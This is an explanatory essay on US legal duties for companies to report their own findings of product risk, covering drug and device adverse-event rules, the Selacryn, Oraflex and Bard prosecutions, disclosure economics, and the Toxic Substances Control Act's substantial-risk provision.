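# Legal duties for firms to report their own internal findings of substantial risk

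## What a duty to report one's own findings consists of

Some laws require a company to tell the government what it has learned about the dangers of its products. The United States has had such rules for drugs since 1962, and later added others for medical devices, industrial chemicals, cars and household goods. More recent rules cover crashes of automated vehicles and, under state laws in California, New York and Illinois, certain failures of the most capable AI models. The rules differ a good deal in what a company must report and how fast.

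A company that develops and sells a product usually learns of its dangers before any regulator does. It runs the tests, receives customers' complaints, and gets the broken parts back from repair shops. A regulator sees little of this unless someone passes it on, and the company has good reasons not to. A report can reduce sales, lead to a recall that costs more than the product ever earned, and help lawyers for injured customers show that the company knew of the danger. Most people who would benefit from the report are strangers to the company, and some will never find out that they were at risk.

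The companies that train the most capable AI models, for example, increasingly use them in-house to automate their research. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) describes outside oversight of this use as limited. If a model misbehaves before its release, the company's employees will be the first to know, and perhaps the only ones.

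### Three kinds of report

Suppose a company that makes electric blankets has its laboratory fold and unfold twenty of them by machine. After about 400 folds, the insulation on the heating wire cracks, and in two of the blankets the wire gets hot enough to char cotton. No customer has complained of a burn. If a law requires the company to report this result, the company sends a hazard report, which is a report of evidence that something could cause harm, whether or not it has.

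If a company's blanket burns a customer's leg, a different sort of law requires the company to file an incident report, which describes that particular event. Depending on how the law is written, the company may also have to report an event that hurts nobody, such as a blanket scorching an empty bed.

The company may also have to send the agency a table every three months showing, for example, 212 warranty claims, 31 complaints that mention heat and nine demands for payment for damaged bedding. Such counts of claims, complaints and repairs are called early-warning data. The company sends them on a schedule, whether or not anyone there has decided that the blanket is dangerous.

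A hazard report can arrive before anyone is injured, but it is the easiest to put off because somebody inside the company must first recognize what a test result means. An incident report leaves less to argue about, but by then someone may have a burned leg. With early-warning data, the agency makes the judgment instead of the company, so the data help only if an analyst looks at the table and notices that 31 is a high number. One fact can belong in more than one category. The burn in Ohio, for example, is both an incident and evidence that what happened in the laboratory also happens in bedrooms.

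### Five questions to ask of any such rule

Reporting rules that look alike can work very differently. They differ mostly in what triggers a report, whose knowledge counts, when the deadline starts to run, who reads the report, and what happens to a firm that fails to report.

The trigger is the legal condition that, once met, obliges the firm to report. For the blanket, it could be a charred sample, a burn that needs a doctor, or the firm's own conclusion that the blanket has a defect. A trigger that depends on the firm's conclusion is weak because the firm has no duty to report if it never reaches that conclusion.

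It can be hard to decide what a company knows, because the relevant facts may be known only to one employee or contractor. A technician at an outside laboratory may be the only person who saw the charring, or a call-center worker may have filed the Ohio complaint under "returns." The law therefore needs a rule for imputed knowledge, meaning what it treats a firm as knowing because an employee knew it or because a careful firm would have. If only senior managers' knowledge counts, firms have an incentive to delay passing bad news up to them.

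The reporting clock is the time a firm has to report a finding, counted from when the law treats the firm as knowing about it. Suppose a technician writes up a result on March 3, the chief engineer reads it on March 20, and a safety committee votes on it on June 9. A ten-day deadline would fall on March 13 if the clock started with the write-up, but more than three months later, on June 19, if it started with the vote. A rule with a short deadline can therefore give a firm more time than a rule with a long one if its clock starts late enough.

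An agency may publish the reports it receives or keep them confidential, and it may have many analysts to read them or few. An unread report protects nobody, even though the firm has met its duty by sending it.

Finally, a firm that hides a finding risks whatever fine or prosecution the law provides, and a jury may award extra damages because the firm hid what it knew. A firm that thinks only of money will weigh these penalties, and the chance that anyone finds out, against the cost of the recall. Most firms hopefully consider more than money, but if the recall would cost more than the expected penalties, the rule relies on the firm's goodwill.

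### Why buyers do not force the information out

According to a well-known argument in economics, called unraveling, a legal duty to report should be unnecessary. The standard sources are Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981) and Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981).

Suppose there are three kinds of electric blanket, which differ only in how likely they are to burn someone. A buyer who knew which kind a blanket was would pay $100 for the safest, $50 for the next safest and $30 for the least safe. A third of the sellers have each kind. Every seller has tested its blanket and can prove the result at no cost.

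If all the sellers keep quiet, buyers cannot tell the blankets apart and pay the average, $60. A seller of the safest kind therefore publishes its tests and charges $100. Buyers then know that a silent seller has one of the other two kinds, worth $50 and $30, so they pay it only the average, $40. A seller of the $50 kind preferred silence at $60, but at $40 it gains by publishing too. Only sellers of the worst kind stay silent, and buyers pay them $30. Buyers now know which kind every seller has, without any law requiring disclosure.

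Grossman showed that the result holds even without competition. His example is a single seller with a closed box that holds anywhere from zero to 100 apples. If the seller labels the box "at least six," a sensible buyer concludes that it holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have written seven. Milgrom had in mind regulated firms and their regulators as well as salesmen and customers. By the same argument, a regulator could assume the worst of any firm that said nothing. Grossman concluded that a law compelling disclosure is unnecessary where disclosure and proof are free. He also noted that the result fails once disclosure is costly, and asked readers to treat the policy conclusion with "extreme caution."

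The caution was justified. *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010) lists eight assumptions behind the argument, many of them strong. For dangerous products, the assumption least likely to hold is that buyers know the seller has tested.

Suppose there are twelve sellers, four of each kind, and half the sellers of each kind have never run a fold test. An untested seller can't prove that it has no results. The two tested sellers with the safest blankets publish, as before, and the other ten stay silent. Six of those ten are untested, and their blankets are worth $60 on average. Two know from testing that their blankets are middling, and two know that theirs are the worst. Buyers can't tell the ten apart, so they pay the average value, $52. A middling seller would get only $50 by publishing, so it stays quiet and the unraveling stops. The two sellers who know that their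 blankets char cotton therefore get $52 for a blanket that an informed buyer would value at $30.

More testing helps, but only partly. If only three of the twelve sellers are untested, one of each kind, the middling sellers publish their results, but the worst can still pass as untested and charge $45. They will keep doing so as long as any sellers remain untested.

*Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) gives this explanation for why managers withhold information from shareholders. It applies equally to a firm that has tested its product but will not say how often. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (Jiang, 2019) uses the example of a hedge fund that trades privately before it opens to investors. The manager shows them a record of recent returns, but however long that record is, there may have been bad weeks before it began. A blanket maker can similarly show a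 folder of reassuring test reports and leave out worse ones. Milgrom recognized that his own theorem assumes a buyer can verify the statement "I have reported everything I know." It is hard to think of a product for which a buyer can do this.

Milgrom also analyzed the case of a buyer who has time to take in only some of the seller's data, say five results out of forty. In one equilibrium, the seller reports the five most favorable results, and the buyer, knowing this, assumes that the rest are no better than the worst of the five. An agency with a small staff is in much the same position as this buyer.

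Unraveling also needs buyers who can check what the seller says. Grossman's examples are things like the weight of a diamond, where a false statement is easy to expose and the buyer can demand the money back. If nobody outside the company can check a claim that a blanket passed its fold test, the seller of the worst blanket will make the claim as readily as the seller of the best. Buyers then learn nothing from the claim, and the price goes back to $60 for everyone. Grossman's remedy for such cases is a warranty, because a seller who knows that its product rarely fails can cheaply promise to pay when it does. This might work for a scorched mattress, but it is no use for a chemical that causes cancer twenty years later, because the victim must first connect the illness to the product. Dranove and Jin point out that consumers struggle to trace even ordinary failures, such as worn brakes, to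 a defect.

Then there is the cost of speaking, which for a firm with bad news includes the recall and the lawsuits. Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu (2026), in *Random Disclosure Costs*, put cost and ignorance into one formula. If $x$ is what the product is worth, $c$ is what disclosure would cost this particular firm, and $P$ is the price buyers pay a firm that says nothing, then

$$P = E(x \mid x < P + c).$$

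Under this formula, buyers pay a silent firm the average value of all the firms that would rather be silent at that price. A firm with no findings has an infinite $c$, and a firm that can publish for free has a $c$ of zero. With the first set of twelve sellers, the formula again gives $52. Contrary to a common belief, costs do not always produce silence. Bertomeu and colleagues show that when disastrous outcomes are frequent enough, buyers think so badly of a silent firm that firms may disclose despite the cost. In a sample of earnings forecasts by company managers, they also found a good deal of bad news that the managers had volunteered. Still, one cannot count on the firm with the worst result to disclose it.

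Real buyers are also less suspicious than the theory assumes. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, had people play a simple game in which a sender could reveal or withhold information. Senders revealed favorable information and withheld unfavorable information, and many receivers underestimated how unfavorable the withheld information was unless they got repeated feedback on their guesses. Firms in an industry can also share an interest in keeping quiet. Dranove and Jin give the example of cigarettes, where the maker of a less harmful brand still does not want to discuss the long-term harm of smoking because the subject puts customers off every brand, including its own.

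Even if all of this worked, the market would serve only buyers. A fire that starts in a blanket can spread to the neighbors, who had no say in whether to buy it.

A disclosure law does seem to help in a situation Grossman himself described, when buyers know so little about what might be wrong that they would not know what to ask. His example was a house with hidden defects. The same is true of a blanket, since hardly anyone would think to ask a shop how many folds the insulation survives. But he expected that under such a law, sellers who feared being sued over an omission would disclose far too much, cluttering the documents until buyers could no longer use them to tell good sellers from bad.

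A legal duty works by penalizing silence, and the twelve sellers give some idea of how large the penalty has to be. Suppose the agency publishes what it receives, and all six tested sellers obey and report. The only silent sellers left are the untested ones, whose blankets are worth $60 on average. A tested seller of the worst kind that breaks the law can now pass for one of them and gain $30 on each blanket, up from $22, because the others comply. On 100,000 blankets the gain is $3 million, so if the agency catches one silent firm in ten, the fine has to exceed $30 million to make silence unprofitable. Untested firms have no findings to report and don't risk the fine, which is why people worry that a duty to report discourages testing.

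### Where the duty is written down

American reporting duties come in several legal forms, some more binding than others. A statute, passed by Congress or a state legislature, binds everyone it describes. Only the legislature can change it, though a court can strike it down if it violates the constitution. Statutes tend to lack detail. For example, a hypothetical statute on blankets might require makers to report serious fire risks "promptly" without specifying anything further.

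An agency fills in the details by regulation, under power the statute gives it. It normally has to publish a draft and consider public comments first. The finished regulation has the force of law, so if it defines "promptly" as within ten days, a firm that reports on the eleventh day has broken the law. Firms can challenge a regulation in court by arguing that the agency went beyond the statute or skipped a required step.

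An agency issues guidance to explain how it interprets the statute or plans to enforce it, for instance that a single charred sample is enough to require a report. Guidance does not bind firms by itself, and the agency can usually issue or withdraw it without asking for comments. Most firms follow it anyway, because if they ignore it they may have to persuade a judge that the agency has the law wrong.

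A consent order settles a dispute between the government and one firm, often without the firm admitting that it did anything wrong. It binds only that firm, not its competitors, but it can be much stricter than the general law. For example, a blanket maker that once hid a test might have to send the agency every fold test it runs for the next five years and pay a set penalty for each one it leaves out.

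## Drugs and medical devices: the first reporting rules, 1962 to 1996

The American duty to report began with thalidomide, a sedative that never went on general sale in the United States. A West German company introduced it in 1957, and it caused severe limb defects in thousands of babies whose mothers had taken it early in pregnancy. An American company applied to sell it in 1960, but Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), kept asking for more evidence of safety. While she waited, doctors abroad connected the drug with the birth defects. The House Committee on Government Operations (1983) concluded in *Deficiencies in FDA's Regulation of the New Drug "Oraflex"* that it was mainly those foreign reports that had spared the United States.

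Until the Drug Amendments of 1962, a company with an approved drug had no general duty to tell the FDA how patients fared on it. The amendments, better known for requiring proof that a drug works, also required companies to keep records of experience with their approved drugs and to report it. The provision is now section 505(k) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. *Other postmarketing reports*, in the government's online code of regulations (the eCFR), still cites it as a basis for what drug companies must report.

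Reporting rules for devices such as pacemakers and catheters came later. Congress gave the FDA broad power over devices in the Medical Device Amendments of 1976, and in 1984 the agency issued a regulation requiring manufacturers to report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions. But manufacturers can report only what they hear about, and most device failures happen in front of hospital staff. So the Safe Medical Devices Act of 1990 extended the duty to hospitals, and a revised FDA rule for hospitals and manufacturers took effect in 1996.

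### What a drug company must report

The FDA rewrote its drug rule in February 1985, and that version, as amended, is still in force as 21 CFR 314.80 (eCFR, *Postmarketing reporting of adverse drug experiences*). Suppose a woman starts taking a new blood-pressure pill and enters the hospital with liver failure three weeks later. Her doctor phones the company on May 4.

The company must decide whether the event is serious. An event is serious if it threatens life or results in death, a hospital stay, lasting disability or a birth defect. It is also serious if, in a doctor's judgment, it might need treatment to prevent one of these outcomes. The woman's case qualifies because she is in the hospital.

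The company must also decide whether the event is unexpected. An event is unexpected if the drug's current label does not list it, even if a chemist could have predicted it. It is also unexpected if it is more specific or more severe than the label's warning. For example, if the label mentions only raised liver enzymes, liver failure is unexpected. The test gives companies a mild incentive to warn, since a fuller label means fewer urgent reports.

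The company must report an event that is both serious and unexpected within 15 calendar days of first receiving the information, in this case by May 19. It must then investigate and send anything new it learns within another 15 days. Other adverse events go into a periodic report, due every quarter for the first three years after approval and once a year after that. The information can come from any source, including foreign sales and unpublished papers.

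The rule covers any adverse event associated with the drug, "whether or not considered drug related," so the company does not have to decide at any step whether the pill caused the liver failure. One patient with liver failure may have a virus or a drinking problem, and neither her doctor nor the company can usually tell from a single case. Twenty such cases are harder to attribute to other causes, but nobody will notice the pattern if the company sets each one aside as unproven. The company is also a poor judge of causation because it stands to lose the drug.

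The one exception is for events in studies of a marketed drug, where the company must file a 15-day report only if it concludes that there is a "reasonable possibility" that the drug caused the event. The company still makes this judgment itself, but studies often have a comparison group, which makes the judgment more credible.

The rule also states that a report is not an admission that the drug did harm, and that the company may deny it. This reduces the legal risk of reporting. A company that fails to keep records or report can lose its approval to sell the drug, which would also hurt patients who depend on it.

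### Selacryn and Oraflex

The first two prosecutions concerned conduct under older versions of the rules, which already had a 15-day deadline for marketed drugs. SmithKline, a Philadelphia company, sold a blood-pressure drug called Selacryn from May 1979 to January 1980. According to a New York Times report of the company's guilty plea, reproduced by the blogger Fiddaman (2007), the drug's French developer told SmithKline in April 1979 that Selacryn had damaged patients' livers. Staff in Philadelphia translated the reports in May, the month the drug went on sale, but never sent them to the FDA. A defense lawyer told the judge that the reports had "dropped through the cracks."

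Multinational Monitor's *Smithkline Faces Suit Over Drug Side Effect* (1981) adds that officials missed the 15-day deadline for reporting twelve cases of liver damage they knew were linked to the drug. Doctors eventually reported 36 deaths and at least 500 severe cases of liver and kidney damage.

In December 1984 SmithKline pleaded guilty to 34 misdemeanors. Fourteen were for failing to report, and the other twenty were for labels that denied any known cause-and-effect relationship between Selacryn and liver damage. The reporting rule was meant to keep companies from making that judgment about causation themselves. The largest possible fine was $34,000, which the judge thought too little, so he ordered the company to pay $100,000 to a child-abuse program. Three of its doctors, who had pleaded no contest, got five years' probation and 200 hours of public service. The plea also led the Defense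 Department to begin proceedings to bar SmithKline from its contracts, according to the Los Angeles Times article *SmithKline could lose some Pentagon contracts* (1985).

The FDA approved Eli Lilly's arthritis drug Oraflex on April 19, 1982, and Lilly withdrew it on August 4. The drug had been on general sale in Britain since October 1980. By the time of the American approval, the company and its foreign affiliates knew of 32 deaths abroad that Lilly had not reported to the FDA, according to an internal Lilly memorandum that the House committee obtained. Eleven of the deaths involved the liver and ten the kidneys, and some involved both.

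Hugh Taggart, a doctor in Belfast, told Lilly's British subsidiary in February 1982 that two elderly women on Oraflex had died of jaundice and kidney failure, and on April 7 he reported three more deaths. He published all five cases in the *British Medical Journal* on May 8, and Lilly told the FDA about them only after that. A Justice Department report, which the Pink Sheet quotes in *Lilly Oraflex Adverse Reaction Reporting Was Limited to Cases Published*, found that this was a pattern. By June 23 the company knew of about 50 unpublished liver and kidney reactions in Britain but had discussed only the published ones with the agency. At least 26 American patients died of liver or kidney failure while Oraflex was on sale.

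In August 1985 Lilly pleaded guilty to 25 misdemeanors, 10 for late reports of liver or liver-kidney reactions and 15 for inadequate warnings on shipments. The court fined it $25,000, or $1,000 a count, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Eli Lilly Pleads Guilty of Failure to Disclose Oraflex-Linked Deaths* (1985). William Ian Shedden, the former chief medical officer of Lilly's research laboratories, pleaded no contest to 15 counts and paid $15,000. These fines were far smaller than what private plaintiffs could win. In 1983 a jury had awarded $6 million in punitive damages over one death in Alabama, though the parties settled while Lilly appealed.

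Lilly never accepted that it had hidden anything. According to the Pink Sheet, a trade newsletter, Lilly argued that it had reported six kidney or liver-kidney cases from its own trials before approval, and that the FDA officer chiefly responsible had said he would still have approved the drug. The Justice Department did not allege intent, and the judge called the violations "totally and completely inadvertent."

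Lilly's supporters also had a legal point. Before April 19, Oraflex was an investigational drug in the United States, and a different rule required prompt reports of "any finding" that suggested a significant hazard. The House committee read those words to include deaths in Belfast among patients taking the marketed drug. Representative Raymond McGrath replied, in a separate statement attached to the committee's report, that both the industry and the FDA had generally read them to mean findings from clinical studies. A senior FDA official gave him some support, since he thought Lilly's silence was probably normal for the industry. The agency soon found that Pfizer had left out at least 26 serious foreign reactions to its own arthritis drug, Feldene.

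The committee seems right about the words "any finding," but a rule that the regulator does not apply as written is a weak basis for a criminal charge. The dispute was over whether the rule covered a death in Belfast, so Lilly had not needed to argue that Oraflex was safe. The 1985 rule explicitly names foreign events, but it would not have settled the dispute because it covers only approved drugs. For drugs still under investigation, the FDA had separately proposed in June 1983 to require reports of reactions from foreign sales.

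### What a device maker must report

The device rule, Part 803 of the same title, resembles the drug rule but applies whether or not an event is unexpected. According to the eCFR's *If I am a manufacturer, what reporting requirements apply to me?*, a manufacturer must report within 30 calendar days once it has information from any source that "reasonably suggests" that its device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury, or that the device has malfunctioned in a way that would be likely to do so if it happened again.

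The bar for "reasonably suggests" is low. The Code of Federal Regulations, under *Generally Applicable Requirements for Individual Adverse Event Reports*, counts professional, scientific or medical facts, observations and opinions, so a surgeon's suspicion can be enough. The same part of the rule exempts a manufacturer from reporting if it has information that would lead a person qualified to make a medical judgment, such as a doctor, nurse or biomedical engineer, reasonably to conclude that the device was not to blame. The manufacturer must keep that information on file, where an inspector can read it.

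The Code of Federal Regulations (*21 CFR Part 803*) treats a manufacturer as aware of an event as soon as any employee becomes aware of it, even a repair technician or a telephone operator. This very strict form of imputed knowledge starts the reporting period early.

A manufacturer must report faster, within five work days, if an event requires remedial action, such as a recall, to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health, according to the eCFR section *If I am a manufacturer, in which circumstances must I submit a 5-day report?*. The five days also start when a manager or a member of the reporting staff realizes that action is necessary, even if the need is apparent only from a trend across many events. The FDA can also demand 5-day reports by writing to the company.

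The malfunction report is the most unusual part of the rule. Like an incident report, it describes a particular event, but it is required because the malfunction might cause harm if it happened again. A company with an established base of hospital customers will receive many reports of malfunctions for every patient who is hurt, because nurses and doctors catch most failures before they cause injury.

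### An infusion pump stops

Suppose an infusion pump is giving a patient a drug to keep his blood pressure up. At 2 a.m. on Tuesday, March 3, the pump stops and its alarm doesn't sound. A passing nurse notices the blank screen and replaces the pump while the patient sleeps.

The hospital has no duty to report this malfunction. *Generally, what are the reporting requirements that apply*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires hospitals to report deaths and serious injuries, but not malfunctions. If the hospital's engineer replaces a fuse and puts the pump back on the shelf, the manufacturer and the FDA may never hear about it.

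Suppose instead that the engineer calls the manufacturer's help line on March 10. An employee answers, so the manufacturer is now aware that the pump failed, and it must send the FDA a malfunction report by April 9. The report is required even though this patient was fine, because the test is whether the malfunction would be likely to cause serious harm if it happened again. If another pump stops without an alarm, the next patient may go into shock before anybody notices.

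On Tuesday, March 24, the manufacturer's engineers trace the fault to a batch of circuit boards, and a manager concludes that only a recall will prevent serious harm. A 5-day report is due by Tuesday, March 31, nine days before the original deadline.

The duties change with what happened to the patient:

| Outcome | Hospital | Manufacturer, once aware |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody hurt | No required report | Malfunction report to the FDA within 30 calendar days, if a repeat would be likely to cause death or serious injury |
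| Serious injury | Report to the manufacturer within 10 work days, or to the FDA if the manufacturer is unknown | Report to the FDA within 30 calendar days |
| Death | Report to the FDA and the manufacturer within 10 work days | Report to the FDA within 30 calendar days |

The rules are weakest for harmless failures (the top row). The manufacturer must report them, but it is the hospital that knows about them, and the law does not require the hospital to share what it knows.

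### Bard's heart catheters

C.R. Bard, which made catheters for angioplasty, knew that one of its models was breaking in patients. In angioplasty, a doctor threads a wire with a small balloon into an artery of the heart and inflates the balloon to clear a blockage. In Bard's Probe A model, the balloon tended to wrap around the wire if the doctor turned the device more than once in the same direction. Bard's redesign, Probe B, fixed this, but there was evidence that its wire broke 25 times as often in patients, according to the appeals court opinion excerpted in *Clinical Trial Issues Result in Criminal Prosecution* on LSU's law school site. The broken tip often stayed in the artery, and the doctor had to leave it there or operate. Bard received many reports of this in early 1989. Some members of its "Crisis Team" urged a recall, but Bard declined.

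Prosecutors said that Bard also concealed ruptured balloons and balloons that would not deflate (Multinational Monitor, *Names in the News*, 1995). Bard agreed in 1993 to plead guilty. According to the judge's sentencing opinion, *United States v. CR Bard, Inc.* (Wolf, 1994), fifty patients had a Probe B tip break off inside them, and at least 17 of them had bypass surgery afterward. It also records that two patients died during or shortly after procedures with another Bard catheter. The judge made no finding on whether Bard's crimes had caused any of this.

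Bard pleaded guilty to 391 felonies and paid $61 million, half as a criminal fine and half in a civil settlement. Only two of the counts were for failing to submit required reports. At least 281 were for shipping catheters from an unapproved facility, changing products without permission, or supplying devices for unapproved tests on people. Prosecutors would have had far less to charge in an industry where firms can sell products without prior approval.

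Bard also differed from Lilly in admitting that it had meant to defraud or mislead the FDA, which turned misdemeanors with fines of $1,000 each into felonies. The payment equaled the government's estimate of Bard's gross sales from the illegal activity, and the criminal fine alone was more than three times the previous record in an FDA case. A payment set at gross sales would still not deter every firm. A company that kept a third of its revenue as profit would still gain on average if it expected to be caught less than one time in three.

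Wolf found it "somewhat frustrating" to punish only a corporation, and he accepted the plea largely because prosecutors had also indicted six people. A jury convicted three of them in August 1995, and they received 18-month prison sentences. In 2001 the appeals court vacated the convictions because of faulty jury instructions, but it thought there was enough evidence for a new trial.

It also troubled Wolf that no employee had gone public. One engineer complained to colleagues in a memorandum that the company was choosing what to sell without adequate tests, and asked whether raising hard questions would ruin a career. People who voiced such doubts faced implicit threats to their jobs. In a later case, over an implant for weakened arteries, the FDA's *Office of Criminal Investigation 2003* describes an inquiry that began with two anonymous letters and a query from a senator's office, and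 uncovered 2,628 unreported events. The manufacturer could hardly claim not to have known, since it had a sales representative in the operating room at every implantation.

### What event-based triggers produce

A reporting duty triggered by an event is hard for a firm to dispute. A firm can always find a scientist who doubts that a drug is dangerous, but it is much harder to deny that a patient has died or a pump has stopped. Prosecutors in the Selacryn and Oraflex cases did not have to prove that either drug had killed anyone, only that the company had received a report and not passed it on in time. Firms can still dispute narrower questions, such as whether a foreign death counts or whether a malfunction would be "likely" to hurt someone if it recurred.

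The drawback is a great many reports from which the agency learns almost nothing. If a 78-year-old man taking an arthritis pill has a heart attack, the event is serious, and if the label does not mention heart attacks, it is also unexpected. The company must then report it within 15 days, though men that age have heart attacks with or without the pill. A popular drug will generate such reports every week.

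Reports like these can be useful when taken together. In July 1982 Robert Temple, a senior FDA official, looked at a British printout on Oraflex that the House committee later described. It listed about 20 deaths from bleeding or perforation of the stomach and gut, by his estimate one for every 25,000 users. Doctors report only some of the deaths they see, and he reasoned that if they had reported a fifth of them, the true rate was about one in 5,000. That seemed high to him even for a type of drug known to cause bleeding.

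His figures imply about 500,000 users, and his estimate depends on the guess that doctors reported a fifth of the deaths. If they had reported half, the rate would be one in 12,500, and if they had reported a twentieth, it would be one in 1,250, ten times higher. The count also doesn't show how many of those patients would have bled anyway. It gave Temple reason to worry, but he couldn't tell from it how large the risk was.

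He also needed the printout. The FDA had made no effort to get foreign data before it approved Oraflex. Its commissioner, Arthur Hull Hayes, told the committee that the agency's files "would literally explode" if it asked every country for every reaction to every drug. The committee was not persuaded, because the two British printouts on Oraflex came to six pages. But the agency was already struggling to handle the reports it had. Its reviewers did not routinely check the file in which Lilly had placed several of its reports of liver disease from American trials. The division that reviewed Oraflex also had a filing backlog in its documents room. In July 1982, more than two months after approval, the staff had not yet entered any of the reactions that Lilly had reported since early the previous December. The backlog included three of the four cases of combined liver and kidney disease that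 Lilly had reported before approval.

Those three reports described the injury that later helped drive Oraflex off the market. Lilly had sent them before the FDA made its decision, and the agency approved a label stating that there was no evidence of kidney damage in the trials.

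## Chemicals: how "substantial risk" was defined, 1976 to 1990

A reporting duty triggered by an event does little good when nobody connects the event with the product, as when a cancer appears decades after someone handled a solvent. The first sign that an industrial chemical is dangerous may be a laboratory result that only the manufacturer has.

The Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA), which President Ford signed on October 11, 1976, gave the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) power over most industrial chemicals. Kahan (1978), in *Reporting Substantial Risks Under Section 8(e) of the Toxic Substances Control Act*, put the number of compounds then in commercial use in amounts above 1,000 pounds a year at more than 9,000. According to EPA (2003), which cites a Senate committee report, Congress wanted to stop companies from withholding findings that would have exposed hazards much sooner.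 Section 8(e) of the act, 15 U.S.C. 2607(e), therefore requires a hazard report, and nobody has to be hurt first. It took effect on January 1, 1977, and consists of a single sentence, which the left-hand column gives in full:

| Words of section 8(e) | What they settle |
|---|---|
| "Any person who manufactures, processes, or distributes in commerce a chemical substance or mixture" | Who must report |
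| "and who obtains information" | Whose knowledge counts |
| "which reasonably supports the conclusion that such substance or mixture" | How strong the evidence must be |
| "presents a substantial risk of injury to health or the environment" | How bad the danger must be |
| "shall immediately inform the Administrator of such information" | How fast the report must go to the head of EPA |
| "unless such person has actual knowledge" | How sure a silent company must be |
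| "that the Administrator has been adequately informed of such information." | What EPA must already have |

Kahan, a Washington lawyer whose article advises companies on how to comply, notes that Congress modeled the sentence on rules for consumer products and cars. The 1966 car law applied only to a defect that the manufacturer "determines" to be related to safety. Section 8(e) is stricter because it applies when a company has information that supports a conclusion of substantial risk, even if no one there has drawn that conclusion.

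Congress left "substantial risk" and most of the other phrases for EPA to interpret. The agency published a proposal on September 9, 1977, and received more than 100 written comments from companies, trade associations, unions, environmental groups and other government agencies. It published the final version, *Statement of Interpretation and Enforcement Policy; Notification of Substantial Risk* (1978), in March, with replies to the main objections.

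The policy statement is only guidance, but EPA meant to use it in deciding whom to penalize. The penalties were up to $25,000 for each day a company failed to report, and up to a year in prison for a knowing or willful violation. A company that withheld a finding for a year could owe about $9 million, hundreds of times the largest possible fine in the Selacryn case.

### Who must report, and what the law treats them as knowing

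The duty applies to companies that make, import, process or distribute a chemical, and EPA counts many industrial users as processors. EPA's *Reporting a TSCA Chemical Substantial Risk Notice* confirms that there is no exemption for small firms or for chemicals still in research. Other laws cover pesticides, foods, drugs and cosmetics. Outside laboratories and consultants have no duty unless they also make, import, process or distribute the chemical, so if a contract laboratory that only runs tests finds tumors, only its client has to tell EPA.

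The term "person" also covers individuals, and the 1977 proposal applied the duty directly to any employee who could understand what the information meant. Companies objected that this would set employees against their employers and produce hasty reports from people who saw only part of the evidence. EPA kept the individual duty but let companies relieve their staff of it by setting up an internal reporting procedure.

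The procedure must tell employees what information to submit, how and to whom to submit it, and the federal penalties for failing to report. The company must then promptly tell each employee in writing what it did with their report. If it did not send the report to EPA, it must also inform the employee of their right to do so, which the act protects against retaliation. An employee who uses the procedure has met the duty to report. At a company without such a procedure, the employee stays personally liable until EPA receives the information. The officers in charge of reporting stay liable in either case.

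A procedure like this might have helped the engineer at Bard whose memorandum about inadequate tests went only to colleagues, though going further would still have taken some courage. Commenters asked EPA to accept anonymous reports from employees. The agency replied that people with a duty to report should identify themselves, and it relied on the act's ban on retaliation to protect them.

Under the policy statement, a company obtains information as soon as any officer or employee "capable of appreciating the significance" of it does. This is narrower than the device rule, under which a telephone operator's knowledge is enough. When companies asked which employees the phrase covered, EPA answered that it included many besides senior executives. A staff toxicologist's knowledge would count from the first day, even if she took a month to tell her manager. A company presumably would not obtain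 information merely because a clerk forwarded it in a sealed laboratory report.

Companies also worried about having to report information they did not have. The proposal would have covered anything a person should have known existed and could have obtained on request. Commenters said this amounted to a duty to search and was especially hard on importers, whose foreign suppliers might tell them little. EPA replied that it did not want to compel searches or extraordinary efforts. But it treated a company as knowing whatever "a prudent person similarly situated" could reasonably be expected to know, and it warned that neither negligence nor deliberate avoidance was an excuse.

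A research director who hears by telephone that rats in a study are dying already has the information, so asking the laboratory to hold the written report until the next fiscal year would not postpone his duty to report. If he had told the laboratory at the start not to call him with bad news, he would probably still have that duty under the prudent-person standard, since a careful director would want to hear it.

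Kahan points out that section 8(e) does not require anyone to run a test, so a company that never commissioned a study has nothing to report. EPA can order tests only under section 4 of the act, and it has to issue a rule to do so. Kahan also thinks a scientist who vaguely remembers reading about a danger does not have to go back through the files to find it.

EPA also applied the duty to information from before 1977 if somebody at the company had reviewed or discussed it since. Commenters objected that "obtains" is in the present tense and so covers only new information. Kahan found nothing in the text or the legislative history to support EPA, but he expected the agency to win in court because judges had already applied the car-defect law to cars built before that law existed.

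### Evidence short of proof

EPA's 1977 proposal would have required companies to report information that "may suggest" a substantial risk. Commenters pointed out that the statute requires more than that, and EPA dropped the phrase. The agency told companies to report when evidence reasonably supported a conclusion of substantial risk, without waiting for proof, which usually comes later. Preliminary results from an unfinished experiment can qualify.

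The evidence must still "reliably ascribe the effect to the chemical." A chemical company therefore has to make some judgment about cause, which the drug rule mostly does not require of drug companies. A practical reason for the difference is that chemical workers, like everyone else, get cancers that nobody can explain. Commenters objected on that ground to a provision covering "any instance" of cancer. EPA answered that a single case is reportable only if the evidence strongly implicates one chemical, or a few. Otherwise, it expected reportable effects to appear as a pattern among people whose main common feature was exposure to the chemical.

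EPA also let companies consider whether other evidence backed up a test-tube result before reporting it. Commenters said that scientists disagreed about what a positive result meant in the Ames test, which exposes bacteria to a chemical to see whether it causes mutations. Weak signs can also require a report when combined. If a group of exposed workers feels dizzy and early experiments show damage to nerve function, the company must report the two together, though dizziness alone might not have been enough.

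### Seriousness weighed with probability

EPA defined a substantial risk as "a risk of considerable concern" because of how serious the effect is and "the fact or probability of its occurrence." How much each factor counts depends on the effect. For cancer, birth defects, mutations, death, and serious or prolonged incapacity, exposure hardly matters, and it is enough that the chemical is in commerce. Environmental harm is reportable only if there is potential for significant exposure, which a company judges from factors such as how much of the chemical is produced, how long it lasts, and how people dispose of it.

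When a company decides whether a risk is substantial, it may not consider the chemical's usefulness or the cost of restricting it. EPA considers these later, when it decides whether the risk is "unreasonable" and the chemical needs regulating. If they counted at the reporting stage, a company could argue that a product was too valuable to present a substantial risk.

Some commenters also wanted to distinguish normal uses of a chemical from abnormal ones. EPA treated the manner of use as only one of several factors that affect exposure. It added that people often cannot tell what normal use is until they know the risks. A worker who does not know that a solvent can harm a fetus may see nothing abnormal about handling it without gloves.

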